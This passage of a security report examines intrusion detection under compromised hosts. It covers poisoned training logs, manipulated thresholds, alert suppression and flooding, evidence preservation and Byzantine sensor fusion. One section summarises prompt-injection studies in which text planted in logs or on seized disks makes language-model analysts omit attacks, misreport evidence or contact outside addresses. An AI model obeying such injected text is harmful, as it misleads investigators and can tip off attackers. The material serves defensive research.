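The MirGuard paper tests poisoning by altering the training graph instead of the test graph. Altering links and nodes in 10% of the training graph lowered the F1 scores of the three earlier detectors to about 0.81. At 50%, they scored between 0.52 and 0.63, while MirGuard scored 0.90. Swapping node features did less harm, and at 50% three of the four detectors still scored 0.89 or more.

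The information-stealing case is a test on a real machine, because the intruder was already active when the training logs began. Xiao and colleagues trained detectors on four days of those logs and tested them on one day. For comparison, they trained the same detectors on clean logs from a sandbox, an isolated test machine. The table shows the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious item above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

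| Detector | Trained on the victim's contaminated logs | Trained on clean sandbox logs |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | 42% | 45% |
| Flash | 49% | 43% |
| Orthrus | 54% | 67% |
| Kairos | 48% | 57% |
| Nodlink | 94% | 55% |

Training on clean sandbox data instead of the victim's contaminated logs helped three detectors and harmed two. Nodlink did well on the contaminated logs because the intruder's activity was rare enough there to remain unusual. It did badly after training on the sandbox, where normal activity looked different from the victim's. Because the comparison changes both the machine and the contamination, it cannot isolate the effect of poisoning, but it does show that using clean records from another machine does not reliably solve the problem. In a separate test with attack-free training data from a different host, the average AUC fell by 27%.

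Xiao and colleagues suggest relying less on local training and more on the content of commands and file names, combined with outside knowledge of attacks. In one example, a language model decoded the mining campaign's disguised command and identified the file it downloaded as a known mining script. Poisoning the history cannot make such a system treat the script as normal, but the intruder can still withhold the command from it.

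### Thresholds fitted to the attacker's data

An intruder who supplies the data can also raise the threshold. How much false data this takes depends on the rule that sets it.

In the web server example, Orthrus's rule set the threshold at 5, the largest error on the held-out records, and the theft scored 6.9. If an intruder had already been on the machine during the held-out period and had caused one record with an error of 8, the threshold would have been 8 and the detector would have missed the same theft.

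Other detectors set their threshold at a quantile, a value that only a fixed share of normal scores exceeds. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for street sensors that count pedestrians. With *n* scores from a calibration period and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at rank (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. For 999 scores and a rate of 1%, it is the 990th. If calibration and later scores come from the same conditions, the method guarantees at most 1% false alarms. But an attacker who supplies ten very high scores among the 999 fills ranks 990 to 999 and so sets the threshold.

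Ying and colleagues' detector calculates a new threshold for each 15-minute window, equal to the mean of the window's errors plus two standard deviations. The threshold adapts to busy periods, but activity within a window can raise the threshold for that same window. If a share *p* of the events have error *L* and the others have none, the threshold is *L*(*p* + 2√(*p*(1 − *p*))). When *p* is at least one fifth, the threshold is at least *L*, so none of the events exceeds it. A program that quickly encrypts thousands of files could have this effect even if it wasn't designed to evade detection.

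These calculations show what is possible, not how often it happens. The closest evidence from a real host is Orthrus's result in the information-stealing case. Orthrus flagged none of the 16 malicious nodes with either the contaminated logs or clean sandbox logs. It ranked malicious nodes better with the clean logs, but contamination was not the only reason for the misses. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues also cite work by Islam and colleagues, who poisoned the procedure that learns an alarm threshold.

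As a safeguard, they propose choosing an attack-free calibration period from the archive and auditing it offline. They concede that nobody can verify that the period was attack-free, and that an adversary who gains access to the archive undermines the guarantee before the detector runs. They also adjust the permitted rate during operation to follow the seasons. This keeps the false-alarm rate close to its target but lets incoming data keep influencing the threshold.

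### Updates that absorb an intruder

Detectors need updating because normal behaviour changes. Xiao and colleagues found that about 20% of the processes on one real machine produced only records unlike anything in the training data. On a machine whose activity changed daily, three of their five detectors flagged more than 23% of harmless items during a week of tests. Retraining on recent data reduces these false alarms, but if an intruder is active during the update, the model may learn to treat the intrusion as normal user behaviour.

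Ying and colleagues built their detector to update itself while avoiding this. It gives every process, file and network connection a suspicion value between 0 and 1. Connections start at 1, because the developers assume attacks come from outside, while processes and files start at 0. Suspicion then spreads along recorded events and weakens at each step. With a decay factor of 0.9, a process that received data from a connection would get 0.9, a file it wrote would get 0.81, and another process that read the file would get about 0.73.

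When a process behaves in a new way, the detector checks how suspicious the process is. If suspicion is low, the new behaviour enters a pool of examples that the model revisits so that it remembers harmless changes. Suspicious processes stay out of the pool, even if the detector raises no alarm about them.

On six DARPA datasets, the detector flagged an average of 95% of the windows that contained an attack, compared with 66% for Kairos, which does not update itself in this way. On average, 43% of the detector's alerts were correct, compared with 33% for Kairos. Ying and colleagues had relabelled the datasets, and Kairos did worse in their tests than in its developers' own paper.

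The DARPA attacks took up less than 1% of the recorded time, and nothing indicates that the attackers were trying to shift a model. An intruder who changes behaviour a little each day would be a harder test. The filter is also incomplete by design, because the pool controls which examples the model revisits, while the update itself uses records from the current window.

The remedy is meant to keep intrusions out of the model's memory, but it also depends on the host reporting its records honestly. All suspicion starts from a recorded network connection, so a compromised host can withhold that record and send the rest. The malicious process then keeps a suspicion of 0, and the detector saves its unusual behaviour in the model's memory as an example of harmless change.

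### A model the intruder can study

Some detectors score events on the monitored machine, so the model is stored there. An intruder who takes over the machine can copy the model to another computer and test versions of an attack there, where failed attempts do not alert the victim. The intruder can then use the version with the lowest score, on this machine or on others that run the same model.

Moving the model to a central service makes it harder to copy, but it doesn't keep a commercial product secret. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* that an adversary can study a forensic product offline if every customer gets the same instructions and workflow. The adversary still has to guess which product the investigator uses and match its version. Breitinger and colleagues did not measure how much studying the product helps, but their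 argument applies equally to a detector that anyone can buy.

Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues tested a detector for pedestrian counters, not computers, against an attacker with full access to its model. The attacker used the model to find false counts that would distort the city's estimate of pedestrian flow without raising an alarm. The detector also checked, independently of its training, that people did not appear or vanish at street junctions, except at places such as building entrances. This check reduced the worst undetected distortion by 54% when the attacker controlled one counter, and by 19% when the attacker controlled a third of them.

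The figures show how much the extra check helps, not how much the attacker gained from seeing the model. They still suggest adding constraints that hold even when the attacker knows every learned parameter. MirGuard's list of possible links is a rough equivalent for hosts, although MirGuard used it for training and not to raise alarms. Such rules would expose impossible records, but a careful intruder would forge only records that the rules allow.

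### Language models that read the attacker's words

Several recent systems use language models to classify, explain or investigate alerts. Yan and colleagues use a team of language-model agents to investigate alerts, and Huang and colleagues use a language model to match events to threat reports. An attacker who can write part of a record can include an instruction or false statement addressed to the model, which is called prompt injection. The attack works even if the log is accurate. Huang and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model.

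Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured the effect with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Their attacker has no account on the victim's network and can only send traffic to its public services. In each test, the model received 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of them malicious, and the researchers added text to one field of each malicious entry. They combined four styles of added text, four levels of defence and three tasks (labelling entries, summarising incidents and recommending a response).

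Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never led the model to label an attack as harmless. False claims of authority, such as a fake note from a security administrator, worked on 68% of malicious entries when the model had no defence. Text that imitated the log's structure and ended with a false verdict worked best on summaries, succeeding 96% of the time. In those summaries, the model rarely called the attack benign but instead left it out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, so software that searched only for a "benign" label would have missed almost every success.

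The researchers used simple defences. They marked each field and told the model to treat its content as untrusted data. In some tests they also removed suspicious phrases, and in others they restricted the model's answers to a fixed set.

| Defence | False authority, labelling | False structure, summaries | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 27% |
| Fields marked as untrusted | 15% | 75% | 17% |
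| Marking and phrase removal | 22% | 27% | 13% |
| Marking and fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 12% |

No defence was best in every column. Restricting the model to fixed answers worked less well than marking alone against false authority, probably because it limits what the model can write but not how the injected text affects its judgement. The margins of error are about seven to nine percentage points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The logs were artificial, and results from a small 2024 model are a poor guide to current models. The researchers found that older work had become misleading. A simulator based on earlier studies predicted that blunt orders would succeed 92% of the time in the labelling task with no defence, but the real model never obeyed them.

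Breitinger and colleagues tested language models that examine a seized computer, where the suspect may have written much of the evidence. They planted text files on disk images and had an agent investigate, using a small model that ran locally. In one run, a planted note led the agent to report that two photographs of rhinoceroses showed triceratopses. In another, a note led it to write a false error report to the examiner's computer. In a third, the agent identified the note as a possible attack but still followed it and contacted an outside address, which could have warned the suspect.

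These single demonstrations give no success rate. In wider trials, the notes misled larger models less often, and some agents never opened the files. Breitinger and colleagues also cite a study in which false comments claiming that someone had already audited the code did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

The remedy depends on what the attacker wants. Restricting an agent's access to files and the network prevents harmful actions but not wrong conclusions. In the photograph case, the researchers let the agent see the images, which it previously could not. One of the two models they tried then noticed that the note contradicted the photographs. This independent evidence helped more than an instruction to be careful would have, but it was available only because the suspect had not altered the photographs.

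Earlier work found that marking untrusted text reduced the success rate of prompt injection attacks from over 50% to below 2%, though an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* recommends separating fields that the cloud provider generates, such as the source address, from those that a client supplies, such as a file name. It recommends that software link events using only the provider's fields, and shorten and clearly delimit the client's text before a model reads it. Its prototype separates the fields when linking events but does not yet protect the model from the client's text. None of the six earlier systems that the paper compares it with treats log content as untrusted.

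This separation works in the cloud because the provider writes its own fields and an intruder in the customer's system cannot change them. But an intruder who has taken over a host can write every field, including those the software normally treats as safe.

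## What do silence and alerts from a suspect machine tell an analyst?

An intruder who can write every field of a host's records can also control whether alerts reach the central service. The analyst must still judge how likely an intrusion is, often with little evidence beyond the detector's reports. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from evidence, shows how much an alert, or the lack of one, should change that judgement.

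### What a quiet machine is worth

Silence here means that records keep arriving and the detector raises no alert. Let *d* be the probability that the detector raises an alert in one day on a compromised machine whose records are true, and *f* the probability that it raises a false alarm in one day on a clean machine. Let *c* be the probability that the intruder on a compromised machine already controls what it reports and suppresses any alert. An alert can arrive from a compromised machine only if the intruder lacks that control, so its probability is *d*(1 − *c*). The probability of silence is therefore 1 − *d*(1 − *c*) on a compromised machine and 1 − *f* on a clean one.

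Suppose a company has 10,000 machines and 100 of them have intruders, so the prior probability of an intrusion is 1%. Let *d* be 0.9 and *f* be 0.01. Of the 9,900 clean machines, 99 raise a false alarm and 9,801 stay silent. If no intruder controls the reporting, 90 of the compromised machines raise an alert and ten stay silent. Ten of the 9,811 silent machines are therefore compromised, so silence lowers the probability of an intrusion to 0.10%. The table repeats the calculation for larger values of *c*.

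| Chance that the intruder controls reporting (*c*) | Silent machines among the 100 compromised | Probability of intrusion after silence | Probability of intrusion after an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.10% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 0.56% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 91 | 0.92% | 8% |

At *c* = 0.9, silence lowers the probability of compromise only from 1% to 0.92%. If every intruder controlled the reporting, silence would raise it slightly, to 1.01%, because clean machines sometimes raise false alarms and controlled ones never would. A careful intruder could remove this difference by letting the usual number of false alarms through.

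Waiting longer helps less when some compromised machines never raise an alert. If the detector has a fresh 90% chance of catching a compromise each day and *c* is 0, three quiet days lower the probability of compromise to about 0.001%. If *c* is 0.5, they lower it only to 0.52%, because half of the compromised machines will stay quiet however long the analyst watches.

The probabilities of intrusion after silence are small mainly because intrusions were rare to begin with. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) notes that when almost all activity is harmless, the probability that a quiet system is safe stays close to 1 whatever the detection rate. But analysts usually ask about a particular machine because they have some reason to suspect it. If a ransomware gang has already disabled the detector on a neighbouring server, the prior probability of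 intrusion might be 30%. Silence then lowers it to 4% if *c* is 0, but only to 28% if *c* is 0.9.

Heinzl and Nissl found that most detector papers assume untampered records, so published detection rates correspond to *c* = 0. If half the intruders control the reporting, a detector with a published rate of 90% catches 45% of intrusions. Someone who relied on the published rate would think silence made a compromise about ten times less likely, when the true factor is 1.8. The published *d* may also be too high even for untampered records, since Heinzl and Nissl cite re-evaluations under more realistic test conditions in which benchmark accuracy proved to have overstated detection quality.

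### Alerts that have to leave before the takeover

The value of *c* depends on how many events the sensor records before the takeover and how likely the detector is to flag each one. Axelsson estimated that an average intrusion affects about ten audit records, based on an earlier study of the traces intrusions left in the logs of Sun's operating system. Suppose the sensor records ten events before the takeover and the detector flags each one independently with probability 0.2. The chance that it misses all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so the chance of at least one alert is 89%.

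Suppose the agent sends its records in batches, and the intruder takes over while the last five records are still on the host. Only the first five reach the central service, so the chance of an alert falls to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Losing half the records has the same effect as a *c* of about 0.25. If only two records get out, the chance is 36%. Sending records promptly therefore improves detection without changing the model.

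Assuming that the events are independent overstates the chance of an alert. One model scores all ten events, and they often come from the same process with the same neighbours in the provenance graph, so whatever makes one event look ordinary tends to make the others look ordinary too. Suppose that half of all intruders disguise their activity so well that the detector never flags it, and that it flags each of the others' events with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.2 per event, but the chance of at least one alert from ten events is now only 50%. In the extreme case, where the detector flags either all the events or none, the chance is 20% however many events there are.

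Real attacks give reason to doubt that silence means a machine is safe. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied attacks on the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Of the 11 that succeeded during the period covered by the network alerts, four were undetectable from those alerts, however many steps the attackers took. Orthrus flagged so few malicious nodes in the cryptocurrency-mining campaign described earlier that, at the same rate, ten independent events would have only a 0.3% chance of producing an alert.

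### Genuine alerts and the base rate

An alert that left the machine before the takeover is the best evidence the detector can provide, because it is based on records from an intact sensor and the intruder can't recall it from the central service. The analyst can use its details, such as which process opened which file and when, though like any alert it could be a false alarm.

Later silence should not cancel such an alert. In the example above, an alert from an uncontrolled machine raises the probability of intrusion to 48%. If the next day is quiet and the intruder has probably taken control by then (*c* = 0.9), the probability drops only to about 46%. An analyst who assumed the detector was still intact would put it at 8% and might close the case.

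The ordinary risk that an alert is false is often large. Axelsson considered a small site that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so that 2 in 100,000 records are malicious. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false-alarm rate has to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for about two thirds of its alerts to be real. At 1 in 1,000, which sounds low, it produces about 1,000 false alarms a day and 20 real ones, so only 2% of its alerts are real. Reducing the detection rate from 100% to 70% matters much less, lowering the share of real alerts from 66% to 58% at the stricter false-alarm rate.

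Yang and colleagues' figures resemble Axelsson's worse case. The centre's network monitor raised 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 on a typical day, and 0.01% of them were connected to a successful attack. About 27% came from failed attacks. Another 49% were benign triggers, where the alert correctly matched its rule but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) likewise found in *99% False Positives* that security analysts attribute most of their false alarms to benign triggers. The centre used written rules on network traffic and runs an unusually open network, so a learned host detector in a company could do better or worse.

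A compromised sensor worsens the base-rate problem because it removes real alerts and leaves the false ones. In the table, every row has the same 99 false alarms from clean machines, while the number of real alerts falls from 90 to 9. An analyst who notices that fewer alerts turn out to be real may conclude that the detector is unreliable, or that the company is safe, when intruders are suppressing the other real alerts.

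### Planted alerts

An intruder who controls a sensor can also fake an alert, perhaps to send analysts to the wrong machine, incriminate an employee or make the company shut down a healthy server. Garfinkel and Rosenblum warned that a compromised host detector may start to report misleading data. They advised treating everything a detector obtains from a monitored machine as potentially false or even harmful, since malformed data could exploit a flaw in the program that reads it.

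In this case, an analyst can't rely on the alert's content, including the process, destination and time it gives. But the alert is usually still a reason to examine the machine that sent it, even if it names a different one. If the agent's key authenticated the alert, either the alert is true, or it is an ordinary false alarm, or somebody who controls the agent invented it. Two of these three explanations mean that the reporting machine has a problem. This reasoning holds as long as compromised machines raise alerts of any kind more often than clean ones.

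Protecting records after they arrive does not help against a planted alert. *CUSTOS* (Srinivasan and Paramadilok, 2026) describes a system that signs and links its records so that later changes are detectable, but notes that this does not establish that a record was true when the system received it.

### Floods

Sometimes an intruder can waste analysts' time with false alerts even if the analysts don't believe them. *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (Ahsan and Liu, 2026) showed that a compromised industrial device can make learned network detectors raise false alarms about harmless messages. The four published detectors tested wrongly flagged between 80% and 100% of the messages. The attacker needs to control one device on the network, but not the detector.

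They then simulated a team that can handle 120 alerts an hour and receives 115 to 119. When the attacker's false alarms made up between 0.8% and 16% of the total, the waiting time of genuine alerts rose from 56 to 154 seconds over one hour, and from 9.49 to 11.41 hours over a day. From the paper's description of the method, these seem to be totals for all genuine alerts. If so, the extra delay over a day is a few seconds per alert, far less than the "several hours" in the paper's introduction.

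But the simulation is a mild case, because the number of alerts never exceeded the team's capacity. If an attacker doubled the load to 240 alerts an hour, the backlog would grow by 120 each hour. A genuine alert that arrived after eight hours would wait behind 960 others, which would take the team another eight hours to clear. Each alert may also take much longer than the simulation's 30 seconds. In a user study for *SherAgent* (2026), a system for investigating attacks, analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for one serious alert. At that rate, a team of nine, the size of the supercomputing centre's, could handle at most 432 such alerts in an eight-hour day.

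A flood of alerts can do harm after it ends. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, reports that overloaded analysts start to suppress whole categories of alerts and skim by severity, which creates blind spots that a capable attacker can use. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), the exceptions that people add to detection rules to quiet false alarms accumulate and persist. An intruder could therefore trigger a flood of alerts about an activity they plan to use later, so that analysts add a lasting exception for it, without touching the detector.

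A flood of alerts can still tell an analyst that something is wrong with the machine sending them, but the alerts are not independent pieces of evidence. Grouping alerts by machine, and limiting how much attention each machine's alerts get, lets analysts keep working through the rest of the queue. However, a real alert from the flooding machine may then wait with the false ones. A lack of response to alerts also doesn't show that nothing happened. Yang and colleagues recall the data breach at the retailer Target, where alerts came in time but the security team missed them.

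### Treating missing records as an event

Many agents regularly send a short message, called a heartbeat, to show that they are running. A rule on the central service can raise an alert when heartbeats or other telemetry stop. MITRE's *Detection of Defense Impairment* (2026) recommends looking for gaps in telemetry that follow suspicious interaction with a security product. It leaves each organisation to set its own "acceptable heartbeat silence duration".

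Elastic (2026) provides a working example, a rule dated 10 February that looks for an alert followed by ten minutes in which the host sends no process, file, network or similar events. Elastic rates the rule as high severity with medium noise, and lists reboots, lost connections, upgrades, crashes and maintenance among the harmless causes of such silence.

Requiring an alert before the gap leaves analysts far fewer gaps to investigate. Suppose each of the 10,000 machines in the earlier example has one unexplained gap a month. Analysts would have about 333 gaps to investigate each day, which would take 55 hours at ten minutes each. If 99 clean machines raise a false alarm each day and gaps are unrelated to alarms, fewer than one gap a month would begin within ten minutes after a false alarm. Elastic's medium rating suggests that such coincidences are more common in practice, perhaps because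 the same upgrade or crash can cause both the alarm and the gap.

Investigating gaps only when they follow an alert takes less work, but it misses any intruder who stops the sensor before it raises one. A company can cover that case on its most important servers by investigating every gap there. Suppose gaps occur on 3% of clean machines in a day and on half of compromised ones. A gap then raises the probability of intrusion from 1% to 14%. That is weaker evidence than an alert from an intact detector, but it justifies a 20-minute investigation of a critical server.

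Neither rule reveals an agent that keeps sending believable records. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for AI agents to report their status, notes that a compromised agent can send correct heartbeats indefinitely, so checks that an agent is alive cannot expose it on their own. The same limit applies to security agents. ASP displays an agent's own reports beside independent observations so an operator can notice a contradiction.

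### Comparing the host with the network

Network records are the most common independent observation. They helped to expose the Ivanti intrusions, which the gateways' own integrity checker missed. In *APTInvestBench*, which contains simulated attacks based on published reports, host records alone were sufficient evidence for 85.3% of the attackers' actions, and network records alone for 37.3%. Only 25.3% of the actions left sufficient evidence in both, which gives some idea of how often an analyst can compare the two. Another 60% could be established only from host records, so an intruder who withholds those records leaves too little on the network to show what happened.

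An investigator can have the records and still miss the evidence in them. Eleven language models that investigated these attacks found sufficient evidence for an average of 44.3% of the actions that the available records could support. GPT-6 Astra reached 80.3% when it had all the records.

Silence from the network detector is still evidence against an intrusion, because an intruder on the host does not control that detector. Suppose that network alerts catch 7 of 11 intrusions, as at the supercomputing centre, and raise false alarms on 1% of clean machines. If *c* is 0.9, host silence lowers the probability of intrusion from 1% to 0.92%, and network silence then lowers it to 0.34%. This assumes that the two detectors miss intrusions independently, which may not hold for a stealthy intruder.

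Mismatches between host and network records also have harmless causes, such as inaccurate clocks. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study in which only about 74% of roughly 8,000 web servers had clocks within ten seconds of a reference clock. A rule requiring a host record within a second or two of each network connection would therefore raise false alarms on many healthy machines. A wider time window avoids this, but gives an intruder more unrelated activity that could explain a suspicious connection.

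### When the detector fails

Host detectors generally fail open when they crash, whereas a system that halts when its detector stops fails closed. Garfinkel and Rosenblum noted that network detectors usually fail open too, including when heavy traffic overloads them. Failing closed is often impractical on a network, because many machines share the connection and cutting it would disrupt all of them. It is easier with a detector outside a virtual machine, because that one machine can be paused while the detector restarts.

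Failing closed denies an intruder the unmonitored period that ransomware gangs rely on, but it turns every false alarm into an outage. If the company above cut off each machine whose telemetry stopped, it would interrupt 333 machines a day. An intruder could also provoke outages by stopping agents or planting alerts. Failing closed therefore suits a few machines that the company can briefly do without and whose compromise would be expensive. When other machines go silent, the company can restrict their access to sensitive systems while leaving them running.

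### Saving evidence before containing the intruder

Automatic responses can destroy the evidence that would explain an alert. When the central service kills a program, it erases the program's memory, which may hold decrypted data, keys and open connections. Srinivasan and Paramadilok tested this using containers, isolated environments that share the machine's kernel. When they started copying a container's memory and killing the program at the same moment, they lost the planted evidence in all 1,000 trials. When the copy finished before the kill began, they kept the evidence in all 1,000.

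Copying a suspicious program's memory before killing it delayed the kill by 0.14 seconds and used about 10 megabytes per event. In another test, copying after the alert recovered a short-lived connection to the attacker's server in 200 of 200 trials, while periodic copies taken every one or two seconds never captured it. A single false alarm takes little time or storage, but at a modelled 500 access decisions a second, unlimited copying for high-risk events would require about 7 petabytes, so the researchers cap the rate.

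An attacker can also use up the cap by flooding it with false events. In a replay of recorded traffic, false high-risk events took 94% to 99% of the permitted copies, and genuine incidents in two data sets were copied only 1.5% and 10.2% of the time. Giving each user identity its own quota raised the rates for genuine incidents to 66.7% and 80.6%, but the benefit shrank as the flood spread over more identities.

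A malicious program that notices the investigation can destroy its own memory. In the tests, this took 3 to 7 milliseconds, while copying the memory took about 65. The experiments assume that the kernel beneath the container has not been compromised. An intruder who controls the kernel could falsify the copy, so an analyst who suspects this should copy a virtual machine's memory from outside it where possible.

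Official advice differs on when to collect evidence. A joint advisory from five governments, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020), tells organisations to collect logs and other evidence first, and then to act without alerting the intruder. For the Ivanti gateways, CISA listed quarantine first, then reinstallation and new passwords, and then the collection of evidence such as running processes. Anyone who followed that list in order would erase the running processes before examining them.

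The better order depends on how quickly the intruder can do damage. Waiting makes sense when the intruder is a spy who has been on the network for weeks, but some ransomware gangs can do their damage in less than an hour. Isolating a machine at the network switch avoids much of the conflict, since it stops the spread and leaves the memory intact. It also works if the intruder controls the agent and would make it ignore an order to isolate the machine. But the intruder may notice the lost connection and wipe the evidence. Records already stored elsewhere would survive, provided the organisation keeps them long enough. At the supercomputing centre, investigations took 53 days on average, far longer than some firewalls keep their logs by default.

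### Rebuilding instead of cleaning

Cleaning a machine means finding and removing everything the intruder changed. The intruder can falsify any check that runs on the machine, so a clean result, like an absence of alerts, doesn't show that the machine is clean. CISA advised organisations that suspected an Ivanti compromise to assume the intruder had full administrative access. It warned that removing malicious administrator accounts might not be enough, because the intruder could have left other ways back in. It recommended reinstalling the software and choosing products that customers can restore from trusted media.

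Rebuilding requires a clean installation source, but not a correct verdict about each file. Stolen passwords still work after a rebuild, which is why CISA told organisations to reset every credential that the compromise might have exposed. If the machine supplied training data for a learned detector, the company should also discard the records from the suspect period and recalculate the threshold.

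A company that rebuilds a machine after every alert will rebuild many unnecessarily. In the example at the start, with *c* = 0, it would rebuild 189 machines in a day, 99 of them unnecessarily, and miss ten compromised ones. With *c* = 0.9, it would rebuild 108, again 99 of them unnecessarily, and miss 91. The unnecessary rebuilds may be acceptable for cloud servers that software can replace within minutes. For a factory controller or a hospital database, the company needs evidence from outside the machine before it takes on the expense of a rebuild.

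## How many lying sensors can a group of detectors tolerate?

An analyst who can't trust one machine can compare it with others, but an intruder may control some of those too. Researchers who study networks of radio receivers and physical sensors have worked out how many false reports a group can tolerate. They call a sensor that the attacker controls "Byzantine", after a puzzle about generals who must agree on whether to attack while some of them are traitors. A Byzantine sensor may report anything and may coordinate with other Byzantine sensors.

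### The 50% limit

In the standard model, each sensor decides whether an attack is under way and sends one bit, "attack" or "no attack". A fusion centre combines the bits into one decision. An honest sensor reports an attack with probability *Pd* when there is one and *Pf* when there is not. An intruder controls a share α of the sensors and makes each one report the opposite of what it decided. The fusion centre can't tell which sensors the intruder controls.

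During an attack, an "attack" report comes either from an honest sensor that noticed the attack or from a Byzantine sensor that missed it. The probability that a given sensor sends one is therefore (1 − α)*Pd* + α(1 − *Pd*). When there is no attack, the same reasoning gives (1 − α)*Pf* + α(1 − *Pf*). Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the gap that the fusion centre can use:

(1 − α)(*Pd* − *Pf*) − α(*Pd* − *Pf*) = (1 − 2α)(*Pd* − *Pf*)

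At α = 0.5 the gap is zero. If the sensors err independently, each possible set of reports is as likely during an attack as without one, so the fusion centre can only guess from how common attacks are.

An intruder who lies selectively still needs at least half the sensors to make their reports uninformative. Suppose a fraction α of the sensors are Byzantine, and they change "no attack" to "attack" with probability *a* and "attack" to "no attack" with probability *b*. An honest sensor reports "attack" with probability *Pd* during an attack and *Pf* otherwise. Across all sensors, the gap between these two probabilities becomes (1 − α(*a* + *b*))(*Pd* − *Pf*), which is zero when α = 1/(*a* + *b*). Since neither *a* nor *b* can exceed 1, α must be at least 0.5.

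The table uses *Pd* = 0.9 and *Pf* = 0.1. With 30% of the sensors lying, a sensor reports an attack with probability 0.66 during an attack and 0.34 otherwise. The last column gives the number of sensors at which a majority vote is wrong less than 5% of the time.

| Share of liars (α) | "Attack" reports during an attack | "Attack" reports with no attack | Gap | Sensors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
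| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.08 | About 420 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No number is enough |

Below the limit, extra sensors can make up for the liars, but the price rises steeply as α approaches one half.

This analysis goes back to Marano, Matta and Tong (2009), who calculated the smallest share of Byzantine sensors that defeats detection. They studied large networks with a cap on the false-alarm rate, and assumed that the liars know whether an attack is under way. The proof above follows Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*. In their model, the fusion centre starts from a known probability of attack and minimises its overall chance of error, and each liar knows only what its own sensor observed. They also assume that all sensors are equally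 accurate and make independent errors, and that the fusion centre is honest and knows the share of liars.

Marano, Matta and Tong assume that the liars know the truth, which fits computer networks better because an intruder knows whether there is an intrusion. Such liars never help by accident, as a flipped sensor does when it misses an attack. If they always report the opposite of the truth, a sensor reports an attack with probability (1 − α)*Pd* during an attack and (1 − α)*Pf* + α otherwise. The limit is the α at which these are equal, *G*/(1 + *G*), where *G* is *Pd* − *Pf*. It falls to 44% for the sensors in the table and to 17% for weak sensors with *Pd* = 0.6 and *Pf* = 0.4. Because *G* cannot exceed 1, the limit is never above half, and it is far lower for poor detectors.

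The limit is also lower without an honest fusion centre. *The Internet of Things* (Chen, Kar and Moura, 2018), a survey of secure inference, describes the Byzantine generals problem, in which generals exchange messages directly and can reach the right decision with up to one third of them traitors.

### Choosing a voting rule

To blind the fusion centre completely, an intruder must make some compromised sensors raise alarms when nothing is happening, which attracts attention. An intruder who only wants to hide will more likely keep them quiet. Quiet sensors can defeat a badly chosen voting rule, but they can't blind the fusion centre unless the intruder controls every sensor, because the formula gives α = 1 when *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.

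Suppose there are 25 hosts with the same *Pd* and *Pf*, and each has a 30% chance of being controlled by the intruder and permanently quiet. A fusion centre that requires 13 votes misses about 9% of attacks. One that requires only seven misses fewer than 0.1% and raises a false alarm 0.13% of the time, but an intruder who controls seven hosts can trigger a false alarm at will. The best threshold depends on how the intruder lies, which the defender usually doesn't know.

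Kailkhura and colleagues analysed how the intruder's most damaging strategy depends on what each side knows. If the fusion centre knows the intruder's strategy and chooses the best threshold for it, an intruder who controls fewer than half the sensors does the most damage by flipping every report they send. If the centre always uses a majority vote and the intruder knows this, a one-sided lie, such as hiding attacks without inventing any, may do more damage.

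A defender who knows only an upper bound on the share of lying sensors can design for that bound. *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2014), a companion paper on large networks, showed that the error then shrinks, as sensors are added, at least as fast as it would if the bound were exact. This guarantee does not hold if the true share exceeds the bound.

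When sensors send numbers instead of votes, the rule for combining them matters even more. If five sensors report 10, 10, 11, 12 and 500, the average is 108.6 and the median is 11. A single lying sensor can shift the average by any amount. The median stays within the range of honest readings as long as fewer than half of the sensors lie. A trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest readings before averaging, also works, but only if it discards at least as many readings at each end as there are lying sensors.

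### Sensors with a track record

A fusion centre that makes many decisions can learn which sensors to distrust. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) studies methods that count how often each sensor disagrees with the group's decisions and isolate those that disagree too often. In the example above, an honest sensor is wrong 10% of the time and one that always flips its reports is wrong 90% of the time, so ten decisions are usually enough to tell them apart.

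Compromised sensors can make themselves harder to identify by lying less often. One that flips a quarter of its reports is wrong 30% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from bad luck over ten decisions. It also does less harm. If 30% of the sensors behave this way, the gap is 0.68, compared with 0.32 if they always lie. Kallas models this as a game in which the intruder chooses how often to lie and the fusion centre tries to guess that rate. In simulations with 20 sensors, eight of them Byzantine, neither side had a single best choice, so each had to vary its behaviour at random.

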